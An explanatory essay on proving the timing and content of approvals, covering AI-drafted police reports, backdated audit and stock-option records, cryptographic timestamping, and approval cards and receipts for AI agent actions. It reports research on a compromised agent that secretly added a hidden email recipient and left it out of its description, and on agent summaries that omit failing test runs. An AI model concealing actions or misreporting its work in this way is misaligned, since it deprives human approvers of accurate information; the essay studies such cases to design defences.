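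An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor do not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. If the report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, nobody can establish whether the officer saw it or the software inferred it from the audio. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but the product manager's account supports its main finding.

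The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what the draft contained. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not even list their Draft One reports. But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name.

California responded with SB 524, a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 524 (AI Use by Law Enforcement)*, a police report written with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report.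 The San Diego Police Department (2025) noted in its order on the law that every agency needs a policy on AI-written reports, whether or not it uses AI.

The bill introduced in the California Legislature (2025) went further and would have required the program to keep every change to the AI's report and identify who made it. Amendments in the Assembly narrowed the audit trail, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Under the final law, a defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the signed report and see what changed, but may not be able to tell whether the officer or a supervisor changed it. The law also doesn't require a digest, so the lawyer has to trust the agency's word that the saved draft is the original.

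When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product unless Axon changed it. Axon planned a retention feature for December 2025. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes the feature as a setting that is off by default. When a department turns it on, Draft One saves the AI's text as the officer first previewed it, but not the officer's later edits.

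The saved draft also doesn't fully record what the officer worked with. Departments can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, to check that officers read the text. These appear only after the preview, so the saved draft lacks them. Officers can also type or dictate notes before the AI writes, and the AI works them into the draft, so a sentence in the "AI" draft may have come from the officer. Axon does not keep the notes, and the audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some.

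The sign-off also has a gap, because an officer can copy up to half the draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before having to sign. To copy the whole narrative, the officer must first type their name under a statement that they reviewed it. The audit trail keeps the full wording of that statement.

Outside California, the rules in late 2026 vary from place to place. Utah requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification of accuracy, according to EFF's review of 2025. By mid-2025, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, had decided to refuse all AI-assisted narratives. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported that several Michigan departments were using Draft One in October, while the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, was still working on a policy. In late November, Grigg's *MCAO warns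 law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, where Axon has its headquarters, had warned police agencies about using AI in written narratives.

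## Proving that the evidence came before the decision

A police department cannot prove when it saved the AI's first draft just by keeping the draft and its digest, because anyone who can write a new draft can also compute a new digest and backdate the files. The date has to come from someone who gains nothing by changing it, unlike at one accounting firm in Canada, where it came from the people who were signing.

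### Backdated sign-offs at Deloitte Canada

Auditors document their work in files called work papers. The auditor who did the work and a reviewer both sign each paper. Until November 2016, Deloitte Canada's software let signers choose the date of each signature. An update then made the software fill in the date automatically, but it took the date from the auditor's own computer, and some auditors backdated their signatures by setting the computer's clock back before signing.

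Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2021), alleged in an order that Deloitte auditors backdated sign-offs in the files of 29 clients between November 2016 and March 2018. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to the order, auditors often began by running a Deloitte program that looks for missing or inconsistent sign-offs, such as a preparer's signature dated after the reviewer's. They then used the results to ask colleagues, including partners, to add the missing signatures with earlier dates.

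The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, fined Deloitte Canada $350,000 in September 2021. It counted at least six affected audits and two affected quarterly reviews under US rules in its order, which Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers* quotes at length. CPA Ontario's 2023 *Settlement Agreement* with the firm puts the province's total at 930 backdated sign-offs in at least 39 audits. Staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen the clock trick but concluded that they could neither prevent nor detect it. They decided against a warning because it might "socialize" the idea. Deloitte paid $1.59 million in fines and costs, Global News reported.

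Within weeks of an auditor raising a concern in February 2018, the firm found a way to lock the clocks. But the locked clocks still belong to the firm, so an investigator who does not trust it needs a timestamp from an outside source.

### Dating a file without trusting the timekeeper

Scientists used to prove the date of an idea by recording it in a bound notebook with numbered pages and none left blank, so that adding a page later would leave traces in the paper. A digital file can be changed without leaving such traces. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to date the data itself, so that changing even one bit or giving it a false date would be detected.

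A simple time-stamping service keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. Such a service can read its clients' confidential documents, needs a lot of storage and may lose files. Clients can keep their documents private by sending only digests. If the service signs each digest together with the date and returns the result, it doesn't have to store anything. But a dishonest service can still sign a digest with any date the client asks for.

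Haber and Stornetta's main solution links each certificate to the one before. In answer to request number n, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time, IDₙ identifies the client, and yₙ is the digest. The last item, Lₙ, is the link:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The link repeats the time, client and digest from the previous request and adds a hash of the previous link, which depends on all the links before it. When the next request arrives, the service also sends the earlier client the identity of the new requester.

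Suppose a law firm gets certificate 41, the AI company gets 42 and a hospital gets 43. The hospital's certificate contains the digest of the AI company's report. If the company and the service later replace report 42 with a better one, an investigator can ask the hospital for certificate 43 and see that the digests differ. The service also cannot give a report next week's date, because its certificate would need digests that other clients have not sent yet.

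The service could still invent a chain of clients long enough to exhaust any investigator. Publishing the chain's latest digest prevents this, because the forger would also have to change every published copy. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used this method since 1995, printing its digests in the New York Times.

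A newspaper has no room for every client's digest. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) therefore combines the digests in a Merkle tree and publishes only the top one. To prove that a document was one of N in the tree, its owner keeps the document and about log₂ N digests. For a million documents, that is 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

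Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme that uses witnesses instead of a central service. The document's digest selects k clients, effectively at random, who must sign it and state the time. A forger has to keep altering the document until the digest selects only accomplices. If one client in ten is willing to lie and k is 20, this takes about 10²⁰ attempts.

Printed digests don't date the report precisely enough for the release case. A digest in Tuesday's newspaper proves that the report existed before the paper went to press, but the investigator cares about the 35 minutes between the approval at 14:25 and the release at 15:00.

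### A timestamp request step by step

The usual way to get a time accurate to the second is to ask a timestamping authority. The internet standard for such requests is RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001). The standard doesn't require the authority to link its tokens, so the client has to trust the authority's honesty as well as its clock.

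At 14:09, the review software in the release case has a manifest whose digest begins 7b2e. It gets a timestamp token in four steps:

1. The software sends the authority the digest, the name of the hash function, and a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once. The evidence itself stays with the company.
2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It should refuse a hash function that it knows to be weak. The standard forbids it to examine the digest in any other way.
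3. The authority adds the time, a serial number that it has never used before, and the policy under which it works. It may also state how accurate the time is. It copies in the digest and the nonce, and signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The software checks the signature and makes sure that the digest and the nonce are the ones it sent. A matching nonce means that the reply is new and not a copy of an older one. The software should also check that nobody has revoked the certificate that vouches for the authority's key.

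The company stores the signed reply, here called T1. If T1 gives the time as 14:09:20 with an accuracy of one second, the authority created it between 14:09:19 and 14:09:21.

T1 proves only that the digest existed by the time it records, so the report could already have been months old. The authority has not seen the report and would have stamped the digest of any file. The token does not identify the company, because the standard bars authorities from naming the requester.

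The standard also allows an organisation to run its own timestamping authority. The organisation then controls both the key and the clock, so an outside investigator has little more evidence than Deloitte's regulators had from the laptop clocks. Some laws give certain timestamps extra legal weight, but a timestamp token proves the same technical fact in every country.

### Placing the approval between two tokens

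Two separate timestamp tokens do not prove which record came first. Suppose the company timestamps the evidence at 14:09 and the approval at 14:25. The tokens prove that the evidence existed by 14:09 and the approval by 14:25, but the reviewer could have signed the approval the day before, when the evidence did not yet exist. Proving the order also requires proof of the earliest time the reviewer could have signed.

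The company can supply one by putting the first token's digest into the approval. The proof then has three steps:

1. T1 is the authority's signature on the evidence digest and the time t₁. The evidence therefore existed by t₁.
2. The approval is the reviewer's signature on the evidence digest, the digest of T1 and the decision. Nobody could have known the digest of T1 before the authority created T1. The reviewer therefore signed after t₁.
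3. T2 is the authority's signature on the approval's digest and the time t₂. The approval therefore existed by t₂.

Put together:

evidence exists ≤ t₁ ≤ approval signed ≤ t₂

For the release, the records could look like this:

| Record | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 14:09:00, company clock | Digests of all the evidence files |
| T1 | 14:09:20, authority clock | Manifest digest 7b2e |
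| Approval | 14:25:04, company clock | 7b2e, the digest of T1, and "approve build r7" |
| T2 | 14:25:10, authority clock | Digest of the approval |

If both tokens are accurate to one second, the reviewer's software signed the approval between 14:09:19 and 14:25:11. This result doesn't depend on the company's own clock, so setting that clock back wouldn't change it.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The hash function must resist collisions, or two reports could share the digest 7b2e. The authority must be the only party that can sign with its key, and it must not put false times in its tokens. The company must keep the evidence, the approval and both tokens. Like any signature check, the proof does not establish who used the reviewer's key.

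The order holds even if the recorded times are wrong. If the authority's clock runs an hour slow, the approval still contains the digest of T1, and T2 still covers the approval. When two tokens are not nested like this, Adams and colleagues allow them to be ordered by their times only if those times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. Two tokens from 14:25:10 and 14:25:11, each accurate to one second, do not meet that condition. An authority can avoid this problem by marking its tokens as strictly ordered, but this works only among its own tokens.

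T2 also protects the reviewer's signature if the key is stolen later. Bayer and colleagues point out that a signature stays credible if it was timestamped while only the real signer could have made it. A thief who steals the reviewer's key in June can sign an approval and date it March, but cannot get a token dated March. Neither can a forger who breaks the reviewer's signature scheme, as long as the authority's own scheme is still secure.

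### Random beacons

Bayer and colleagues give a general principle for dating a document. To prove that it is newer than some moment, its author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. To prove that it is older than some moment, the author must use it to cause an event that other people can observe.

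A random beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, serves the same purpose as the newspaper. NIST designed its beacon, for example, to publish 512 random bits every minute. If the review software includes the number from 14:25:00 in the signed approval, the signature cannot have been made before then.

| | T1 in the approval | Beacon number in the approval |
|---|---|---|
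| Earliest time for the signature | When the authority stamped the evidence | When the beacon published the number |
| Link to the evidence | Yes | None |
| Who could cheat | An authority that issues tokens with false times | A beacon operator that leaks numbers early |
| Possible signing time, given T2 | 14:09:19 to 14:25:11 | 14:25:00 to 14:25:11 |

The beacon narrows the window from almost 16 minutes to 11 seconds, but it cannot replace T1, because a beacon number is unrelated to the report. The approval can contain both T1 and the beacon number. A dishonest company could use an old beacon number, but that would only widen the window again.

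Beacons can also help to date the evidence itself if the evaluation platform uses the beacon number to choose which test prompts the agent runs. Nobody could then have known in advance which results the report would need. An agent that had already run every prompt in the collection could still select from old results. Copying the number into the finished report proves little, since someone could paste today's number into a text from last year.

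### Where a correct order can mislead

The proof establishes the order of the signatures, but people often decide before they sign. The reviewer may have decided at 14:11 after reading one line of the summary. A manager may have promised the release to a customer the day before and told the reviewer to approve whatever evidence arrived. In both cases the signature still falls between T1 and T2.

A company can also build a valid chain after the fact. Suppose it releases the model at 15:00 without any review. At 17:30 it has the agent write a report, gets T1 at 17:31, finds a willing reviewer, and gets T2 at 17:33. Every digest and signature passes, and the timestamps correctly show that the report existed before the approval. The investigator can detect the problem only by comparing T2 with the release time.

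That comparison needs a release time that the company cannot set, such as the time the model appeared on another firm's download site or the time of the first request in a customer's own logs. The company's release log and a timestamp token on the release record are not enough. The token shows only the latest time the release could have happened, and the actual release might have been hours earlier.

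The company can supply stronger evidence by including the digest of T2 in the package it ships. Each customer's copy then proves that the company assembled the package after the approval. If a model stays inside the company, no customer has a copy, so the investigator must again rely on the company's word about when people started using it.

Honest companies have to plan for the comparison too. If the authority is offline and T2 arrives at 15:04, nobody can tell from the records whether the approval was signed at 14:25 or just after the release. The release software should therefore block the release until it has checked T2.

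### Timestamping eight versions and revealing one

The cryptographers who "predicted" the 2008 US election needed twelve files with the same digest because they published only one digest. With timestamps, they could have avoided the difficult work of making the digests match. An authority could have stamped twelve ordinary files with different digests, and after the election they could have shown only the file with the winner's name. The authority would not have known that the files were related.

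A company can do the same with a safety report. Suppose three things are uncertain at the time of release: whether the model will leak private data, whether it will help someone commit a crime, and whether it will fail in languages other than English. Each has two outcomes, so there are eight combinations. The company prepares eight reports, each warning of a different combination, and timestamps them all at 14:09. If it holds the reviewer's key, it can also add an approval and a second token to each. A year later it presents the one report that warned of exactly what went wrong, with a complete and valid chain.

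Checking that one report cannot reveal the other seven. The remedy is a single numbered series for each decision, like the notebook with numbered pages. Before testing starts, the company registers the decision with an outside party. Each version and each approval then gets the next number in the series, contains the digest of the previous entry, and receives its own token. The outside party accepts only one entry for each number.

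| Number | Entry | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision opened: release of build r7 | 13:00 |
| 2 | Manifest 7b2e | 14:09 |
| 3 | Approval of entry 2 | 14:25 |
| 4 | Series closed after four entries | 14:50 |

With eight reports, the manifests would be entries 2 to 9, and the investigator would ask to see all of them. The company could not drop one unnoticed, because the next entry contains its digest. Haber and Stornetta suggested a similar method for ordinary business records, in which a company adds the digest of each new document to a daily log and timestamps only the log. An auditor can later tell whether anyone has destroyed a document. Bayer and colleagues recommend a simple chain rather than a tree when the exact sequence of entries matters.

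The company could respond by opening eight series for the same release, so the outside party has to refuse a second series for the same build, or at least publish a list of every series opened. The company could get around a ban by registering eight nearly identical builds, but it would then have to explain seven registrations that led to no release.

### Why a blockchain's order can be wrong

Some designs replace the timestamping authority with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single organisation can issue a false time. Brömme proposes this for the records of AI agents, but distinguishes fixing evidence in time from ordering events. The relevant time is when the ledger verifiably includes the digest and, on some systems, can no longer reverse the entry. The digest existed by then, though the event it describes may be older.

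Entries can also reach the ledger in the wrong order. Fees, batching and network delays affect how long an entry waits. In the release case, the 14:25 approval might wait until 15:10 because the company offered a low fee, while the record of the 15:00 release enters the ledger at 15:02. Anyone who relied on the ledger's order would conclude that the company released the model first and approved it later.

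Brömme's solution is to record the order in the entries themselves. A separate component, the evidence controller, gives each event a sequence number and the hash of the event before it. The release record would then contain the hash of the approval, even if the release record reached the ledger first. This establishes a sequence and a declared dependency, but it doesn't show that the approval caused the release, because the company might have released the model at 15:00 whatever the reviewer decided.

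### How soon the outside record has to follow

Since stamping every event separately takes time and money, many systems timestamp entries in batches. Racioppi's design does this at regular checkpoints. Racioppi concedes that an operator can suppress entries before the next checkpoint, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. If the company's checkpoints fell on the hour, the colleague who tidied up the report at 14:40 could then also replace the 14:09 manifest and, with the reviewer's key, the approval. The 15:00 token would cover only the new versions, leaving no outside record of the old ones.

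A hash chain alone doesn't prove that the evidence came before the decision, because whoever holds the signing key can edit the history and re-sign it from any point onwards, as Sahu notes. Once a timestamping authority signs a timestamp token for the chain's latest entry, that entry and everything before it can no longer be changed without detection. Brömme therefore recommends anchoring approvals and other high-impact events immediately and leaving routine messages for the next batch.

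Executive stock options provide an unusually good measure of how much such delays matter. A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. An executive who can choose the grant date afterwards will pick a day when the price was low. In a complaint against the software company Peregrine Systems, the US securities regulator (SEC) alleged that an administrator looked back over the time between quarterly board meetings and chose the day with the lowest price.

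Until 29 August 2002, executives could report a stock option grant as late as 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. After that, they had two business days. Heron and Lie, in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared abnormal returns around grants to chief executives before and after the change. Abnormal returns are share price changes beyond what general market factors predict.

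In the two and a half years before the rule, abnormal returns added up to −5.61% in the 30 trading days before a grant and +3.67% in the 30 days after it. Executives seemed to receive options just when the share price was lowest. After the rule, most of the pattern disappeared at comparable companies. The average abnormal gain on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%.

The pattern was absent from grants reported within a day and strongest for those reported after four days or more. If executives had simply been good at predicting prices, or had held back good news until after their grants, the pattern would not have depended on how quickly they were reported. Closer scrutiny after the Enron scandal may have discouraged some backdating, but it does not explain why late reports differed from prompt ones in the same period.

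In a follow-up, Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how many grants someone had manipulated. Without manipulation, the share price should do worse after the grant than before it about half the time. If companies manipulate a fraction p of grants, and all of these do better afterwards, then the fraction that does worse is

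q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

If 38.5% of grants do worse, for example, then p = 1 − 0.77 = 23%. The estimates for unscheduled grants at the market price were as follows:

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 23.0% |
| After the rule, all | 10.0% |
| After the rule, filed on time | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 19.9% |

For grants filed within one day, the estimate was only 0.3%. The method also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news, but the low figure for prompt filings suggests that backdating accounts for nearly all of the total.

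The figures probably overstate what a deadline achieves by itself, because people who want to backdate have a reason to file late. Still, the rule cut the estimated share by more than half, even though about a fifth of the grants in the first study missed the deadline and the SEC rarely punished late filing. Software that refuses to release a model without T2 would not depend on enforcement in the same way. But it would need a deadline much shorter than two days, because the company in the release case ships the model 35 minutes after the approval.

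### Renewing timestamps before they fail

The ordering proof fails if someone steals the authority's key, because the thief can then create T1 and T2 with any times, and the forgeries look exactly like real tokens. An investigator can still tell them apart if the authority keeps a log of every token it issued and the thief could not change that log. Adams and colleagues mention that an authority's policy may offer such a log. The company can also get each token from two unrelated authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

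Tokens can also fail without a theft. The authority's certificate expires after some years, and its signature scheme or hash function may become insecure. Haber and Stornetta noticed that an insecure function does more damage to timestamps than to other uses of cryptography. Bank transfers remain valid if the function that protected them is broken later, but breaking a timestamp's function casts doubt on every earlier timestamp that used it, because a forger can now produce ones that look old.

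The remedy is to timestamp the old timestamps while they are still secure. Suppose the company gets a new token, T3, for T1 and T2 in 2031 from an authority with a stronger signature scheme, and somebody breaks the old scheme in 2035. An investigator in 2040 checks T3, which proves that T1 and T2 existed in 2031. Nobody could forge them then, so the investigator can still trust their times of 14:09 and 14:25.

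Renewing a timestamp requires a new timestamp that covers the document and the old certificate together. The certificate contains only the document's old digest, so if someone later learns to make a different file with the same digest, a renewal of the certificate alone fits both files. Haber and Stornetta originally said that renewing the certificate was enough, a mistake they corrected a year later with Bayer.

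IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, published as RFC 4998, is the internet standard for long-term archives. It requires a new timestamp that covers the original data and its earlier timestamps before anyone compromises the old method. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, part of the documentation for a widely used cryptography library, distinguishes the standard's two kinds of renewal. When only the old token is at risk, for instance because its certificate will soon expire, the archive timestamps that token again. When the hash function is weakening, the archive has to hash the evidence again with a new function, which a company cannot do if it has deleted the evidence and kept only the digests.

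Archives have to act before a cryptographic scheme breaks, and they may get little warning. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number of the kind that RSA keys use, and cryptographers have long warned that 1024-bit keys are too short.

Suppose an archive holds a token that an authority signed in 2006 with a 1024-bit key. Anyone who factors that key can make new tokens dated 2006. If the archive renewed its token in 2015 with a longer key, the token is still good evidence. Otherwise, renewing it today proves only that it existed in late 2026, when a forger may already have been able to make it. Tokens signed with 2048-bit keys are far harder to forge by factoring, but the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are a reason to renew those early too.

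An archive that no longer trusts any available signature scheme can fall back on the method from 1991. Haber and Stornetta observed that linking fixes the order of documents even without signatures. The archive can combine the digests of its evidence and old tokens in a Merkle tree and print the top digest in a newspaper. The printed digest gives only the date of the renewal, but a forger would have to break the hash function or replace the newspapers to change what it covers.

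## Linking the decision to what was on the screen

In the release case, the two timestamp tokens prove that the reviewer's key signed the manifest digest 7b2e between 14:09:19 and 14:25:11. But the reviewer saw only what the review software displayed from the stored files, not the files themselves or the digest. If the software displayed "1 failed test" but submitted the digest of a report with three for signing, every digest, signature and timestamp would still be valid.

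Ordinary signing devices don't close this gap. Many people now sign with a passkey, a private key that a phone or computer uses only after checking a fingerprint or PIN. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the device signs the value a web page gives it without displaying that value, so the person sees only what the page shows. To close the gap, the company needs a display binding, which links the approved content to what the reviewer's software reports displaying.

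### An old problem with digital signatures

Cryptographers call the missing property "what you see is what you sign". Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with coining the phrase in 1998. Around the same time, other researchers argued that a binding signature needs a computer with secure input and output, and that small portable devices would be an economical way to provide one.

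Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that the phrase is wrong as it stands. Nobody sees the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them, and whoever checks the signature later may see a different one. They write F_S for everything the signer's computer does to turn a document into a picture, and F_V for what the later reader's computer does. The requirement is then

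F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

where ≡ means that the two pictures have the same meaning. This must hold for every later reader, at any time and on any computer. The pictures need not be identical, just as a faxed order can be valid although the copy is less sharp than the original.

In the release case, F_S is the reviewer's browser at 14:10 and F_V is the investigator's browser six months later. If the saved page contains a script that shows the table of failures only from the next day on, the investigator sees a table that the reviewer did not, even though the file and its digest have not changed.

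Early solutions tried to control how the picture is made. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* used signed stylesheets, which fix the instructions for turning a data file into a readable page. The method in Josang and Alfayyadh's *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008) works directly only for plain ASCII documents, and richer layouts need a specially defined language. Soderstrom's *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (2014) proposed signing the exact visual impression. Designers of systems for AI agents now face the same choice between fixing the display instructions, restricting the content and keeping the picture.

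### Approval cards

Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes how a tool for running AI agents asks people for permission. The card contains the name of the tool that the agent wants to use, a digest of the action's details, the agent's stated reason, an estimate of the possible damage, instructions for undoing the action, and an expiry time. For the release, the process would have five steps:

1. The software puts all the fields into one record and hashes it, which gives, say, 8f13. It writes the record and the digest to its log.
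2. The chat program displays the fields word for word.
3. The reviewer's decision must return the digest 8f13. If anyone has changed a field, the returned digest matches no card in the log, and the software refuses the decision.
4. The software checks the expiry time against its own clock. It refuses and logs a late approval even if the chat window still displays the button.
5. Later, a checking program hashes every logged card again and confirms that each decision returned the right digest in time.

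The chat program handles the digest and the display separately, so a faulty or malicious one could show the reviewer different text and still return 8f13. The claim in Bernstein's documentation that such a decision commits to exactly what the person saw is therefore too strong. The card also identifies the action's details only by a digest, so the reviewer has to rely on the reason the agent gives to learn, for example, which build it wants to release.

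The log is also hard for outsiders to use because it relies on HMAC. An investigator needs the secret key to check it, and a company that has the key could rewrite it. This weakness is common. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for building agents and, by their reading, none produces an approval record that a third party can verify.

### Authorization receipts

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a record that outsiders can check, signed with a key the operator does not hold. It is an Internet-Draft, and revision 12 dates from 16 August 2026. The IETF publishes Internet-Drafts as their authors' work in progress, not as standards, and they expire after six months.

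A receipt for the release would come about as follows:

1. The software writes the action as structured data, such as "release build r7 on evidence 7b2e", and hashes it.
2. It creates an authorization context, which contains the action's digest, the digest of the release policy, a nonce, and the times of issue and expiry. The context can also contain a display digest, which covers the content that the reviewer is supposed to see.
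3. The program on the reviewer's device draws a readable page from the action data itself. The draft forbids it to use a separately supplied description.
4. The reviewer confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the digest of the whole context. If the reviewer refuses, the device signs the refusal.
5. Anyone checking the receipt recomputes the action digest and the display digest and compares them with the signed ones.

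If the company later produces a page with different content, that page's digest won't match the display digest the reviewer signed. The display digest is optional, but whoever relies on the receipt can require it. If they do, they must reject any receipt whose display evidence is missing, does not match, or comes from a source they have not chosen to trust.

The nonce and the expiry time prevent anyone from reusing an old approval. The draft's example allows 15 minutes, which is enough to check a bank transfer but not to read a safety evaluation. Too short a window gives reviewers a reason to skim. If the software had issued the context when the reviewer opened the evidence at 14:10:00, the context would have expired at 14:25:00, four seconds before the reviewer signed.

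Schrock calls a misleading display the most serious risk in the protocol, because the reviewer can sign one action while believing it is another. For high-value actions, the draft requires the policy to specify the display template, so that the policy's digest covers it. Above a threshold the organisation sets, the most important details must also appear on a second screen whose content the operator did not write.

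### Rebuilding the text from the signed data

A companion draft from September, *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), adds a fixed renderer. This is a program that turns the same data into exactly the same text on every computer, whatever the date or language settings. It reads a fixed list of fields in a fixed order and gives each one a fixed label. A version for safety evaluations might produce this:

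```
Action: release
Build: r7
Evidence: 7b2e
Failed tests: 3
```

An investigator can check the company's claim about what the reviewer saw by running the same renderer on the signed data. If the company claims that the page showed "Failed tests: 1" but the rebuilt page shows a different number, the claim doesn't match the signed data. The renderer must also neutralise characters that could make text misleading, such as those that reverse its direction, and refuse to draw the page if it cannot display a value safely.

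The draft also adds a display attestation. The program on the reviewer's device signs a statement that it showed this text for this action, and the company stores the statement with the receipt. Anyone can check that the text follows from the signed data, but they still have to trust the program to have displayed it. Schrock concedes that a malicious program can attest to the expected text while displaying something else, and that this attack can remain easy to carry out on a large scale.

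A renderer can hide a difference without showing anything false. If it rounds pass rates to whole percentages, 3 failures in 100 tests and 33 failures in 1,000 both become "97% passed". The text can be rebuilt correctly in both cases, but the reviewer cannot tell them apart. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require different actions to produce different cards. They found that a prompt feature of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, produced identical prompts for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Both payments went through after the answer "accept".

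HARP, short for Human Authorization & Review Protocol, moves the decision to a phone. The phone signs the digest of the exact plan, code change or command, together with a nonce and an expiry time. Software on the agent's side blocks the action unless the decision matches. HARP offers no guarantee against compromised devices. It also isn't a specification for user interfaces, so it doesn't settle how a phone should display a change that spans many files.

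| Design | What the decision commits to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval card | The digest of the card's fields | The person signs nothing, and the chat program could display another text |
| Authorization receipt | A signed context with the action's digest and, where required, a display digest | The display digest does not prove what appeared on the screen |
| Receipt with fixed renderer and attestation | The same context, plus a text that anyone can rebuild | A dishonest program can sign a false attestation |
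| HARP | A signed digest of the exact plan, change or command | The protocol does not specify how the phone displays it |

### How much a trusted card helps

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of replacing the agent's description with a card that trusted software builds from the actual action. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to another address and left the copy out of its description. The researchers asked 15 language models whether to approve the email. All 15 approved when they saw the agent's description, and all refused when they saw the trusted card, which listed both recipients.

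Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card. Placeholder text in the test emails caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%.

The researchers also simulated approvers with different habits. One that carefully compared the card with the task let 3% of attacks through, compared with 54% when it saw the agent's description instead. One that believed whatever the agent wrote did no better with the trusted card, because the card still included the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, that approver's failure rate fell from 54% to 5%.

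A card can also show too little. European payment rules require the payer to see the amount and the payee, and they tie the code that authorises an online payment to both. In one simulation, 20% of attacks got through when the card showed only those two details, compared with 6% for the full card, because the attack was often in the text of an email or in an extra recipient.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar card for browsers that AI agents operate. Their software reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit, because a malicious page can put a false label on a button. It then displays the card in the browser's own frame, where the page cannot alter it. In a test with 24 scenarios, the attack success rate without the card varied by model but was at least 68%. No attacks succeeded with the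 card.

Both projects used programs or language models in place of human approvers, so the figures do not predict how many attacks a person would catch. The results still show that no approver, human or automated, can notice a detail that is missing from the display.

### From a card to long evidence

Unlike a payment, a safety evaluation doesn't fit on one card. The reviewer in the release case can follow links to the transcripts, one of which might have 2,000 lines. If the screen holds 40 lines, the first screen shows 2% of that transcript. The file's digest covers all 2,000 lines, so the approval looks the same whether or not the other lines appeared on screen.

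The company can divide the transcript into 50 parts and give each part a digest. The review software logs each part as it displays it, and the approval contains the digest of that log. If the model's dangerous answer is in part 12 and the log lists only parts 1 to 6, the answer never reached the screen, according to the software's log.

A collapsed section can hide a full table of failures behind its heading, so the log also has to record which sections were open at the start and which ones the reviewer opened. The release policy can forbid collapsing certain content, such as failed tests. On the card that Kodathala and colleagues designed, the agent's own explanation starts out collapsed, while the details of the action are open.

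Charts are harder, because the same numbers can give very different impressions. Suppose a bar chart is 200 pixels high and compares a build that passed 97% of its tests with one that passed 99%:

| Vertical axis | Bar for 97% | Bar for 99% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 194 pixels | 198 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 90% to 100% | 140 pixels | 180 pixels | 40 pixels |

A digest of the numbers would be the same for both charts, so the company has to save the chart's settings too, or follow Soderstrom and save the picture. It can't rely on redrawing the chart later and comparing digests, because two computers may smooth the edge of a letter differently, and one changed pixel gives a new digest. It is safer to draw the chart once on a server, hash the image and send that image to the reviewer. The numbers still belong in the manifest so that the investigator can check whether the picture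 matches them.

When the reviewer opens a linked transcript, the review software can check it against its digest in the manifest and log that digest too. If the file has changed, the software does not display it.

The AI-written summary is the most important part of the view, because a busy reviewer may read nothing else. A display binding can prove that the software showed the summary, but the summary has the same weakness as an agent's description of its own email. If the agent mentions only run 4, a reviewer who reads only the summary won't learn about the other runs, even if the software displayed it faithfully.

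The review software can reduce this risk by calculating the key facts from the raw results and placing them above the summary. With invented numbers, the top of the page might read:

```
Test runs: 5
Failed tests in each run: 9, 7, 8, 3, 6
Run described in the report: 4
```

Fixed code reads these numbers from the evaluation platform's files, so the agent cannot leave out the other four runs if the platform saved them. But someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, so an unexpected problem may appear only in the transcripts.

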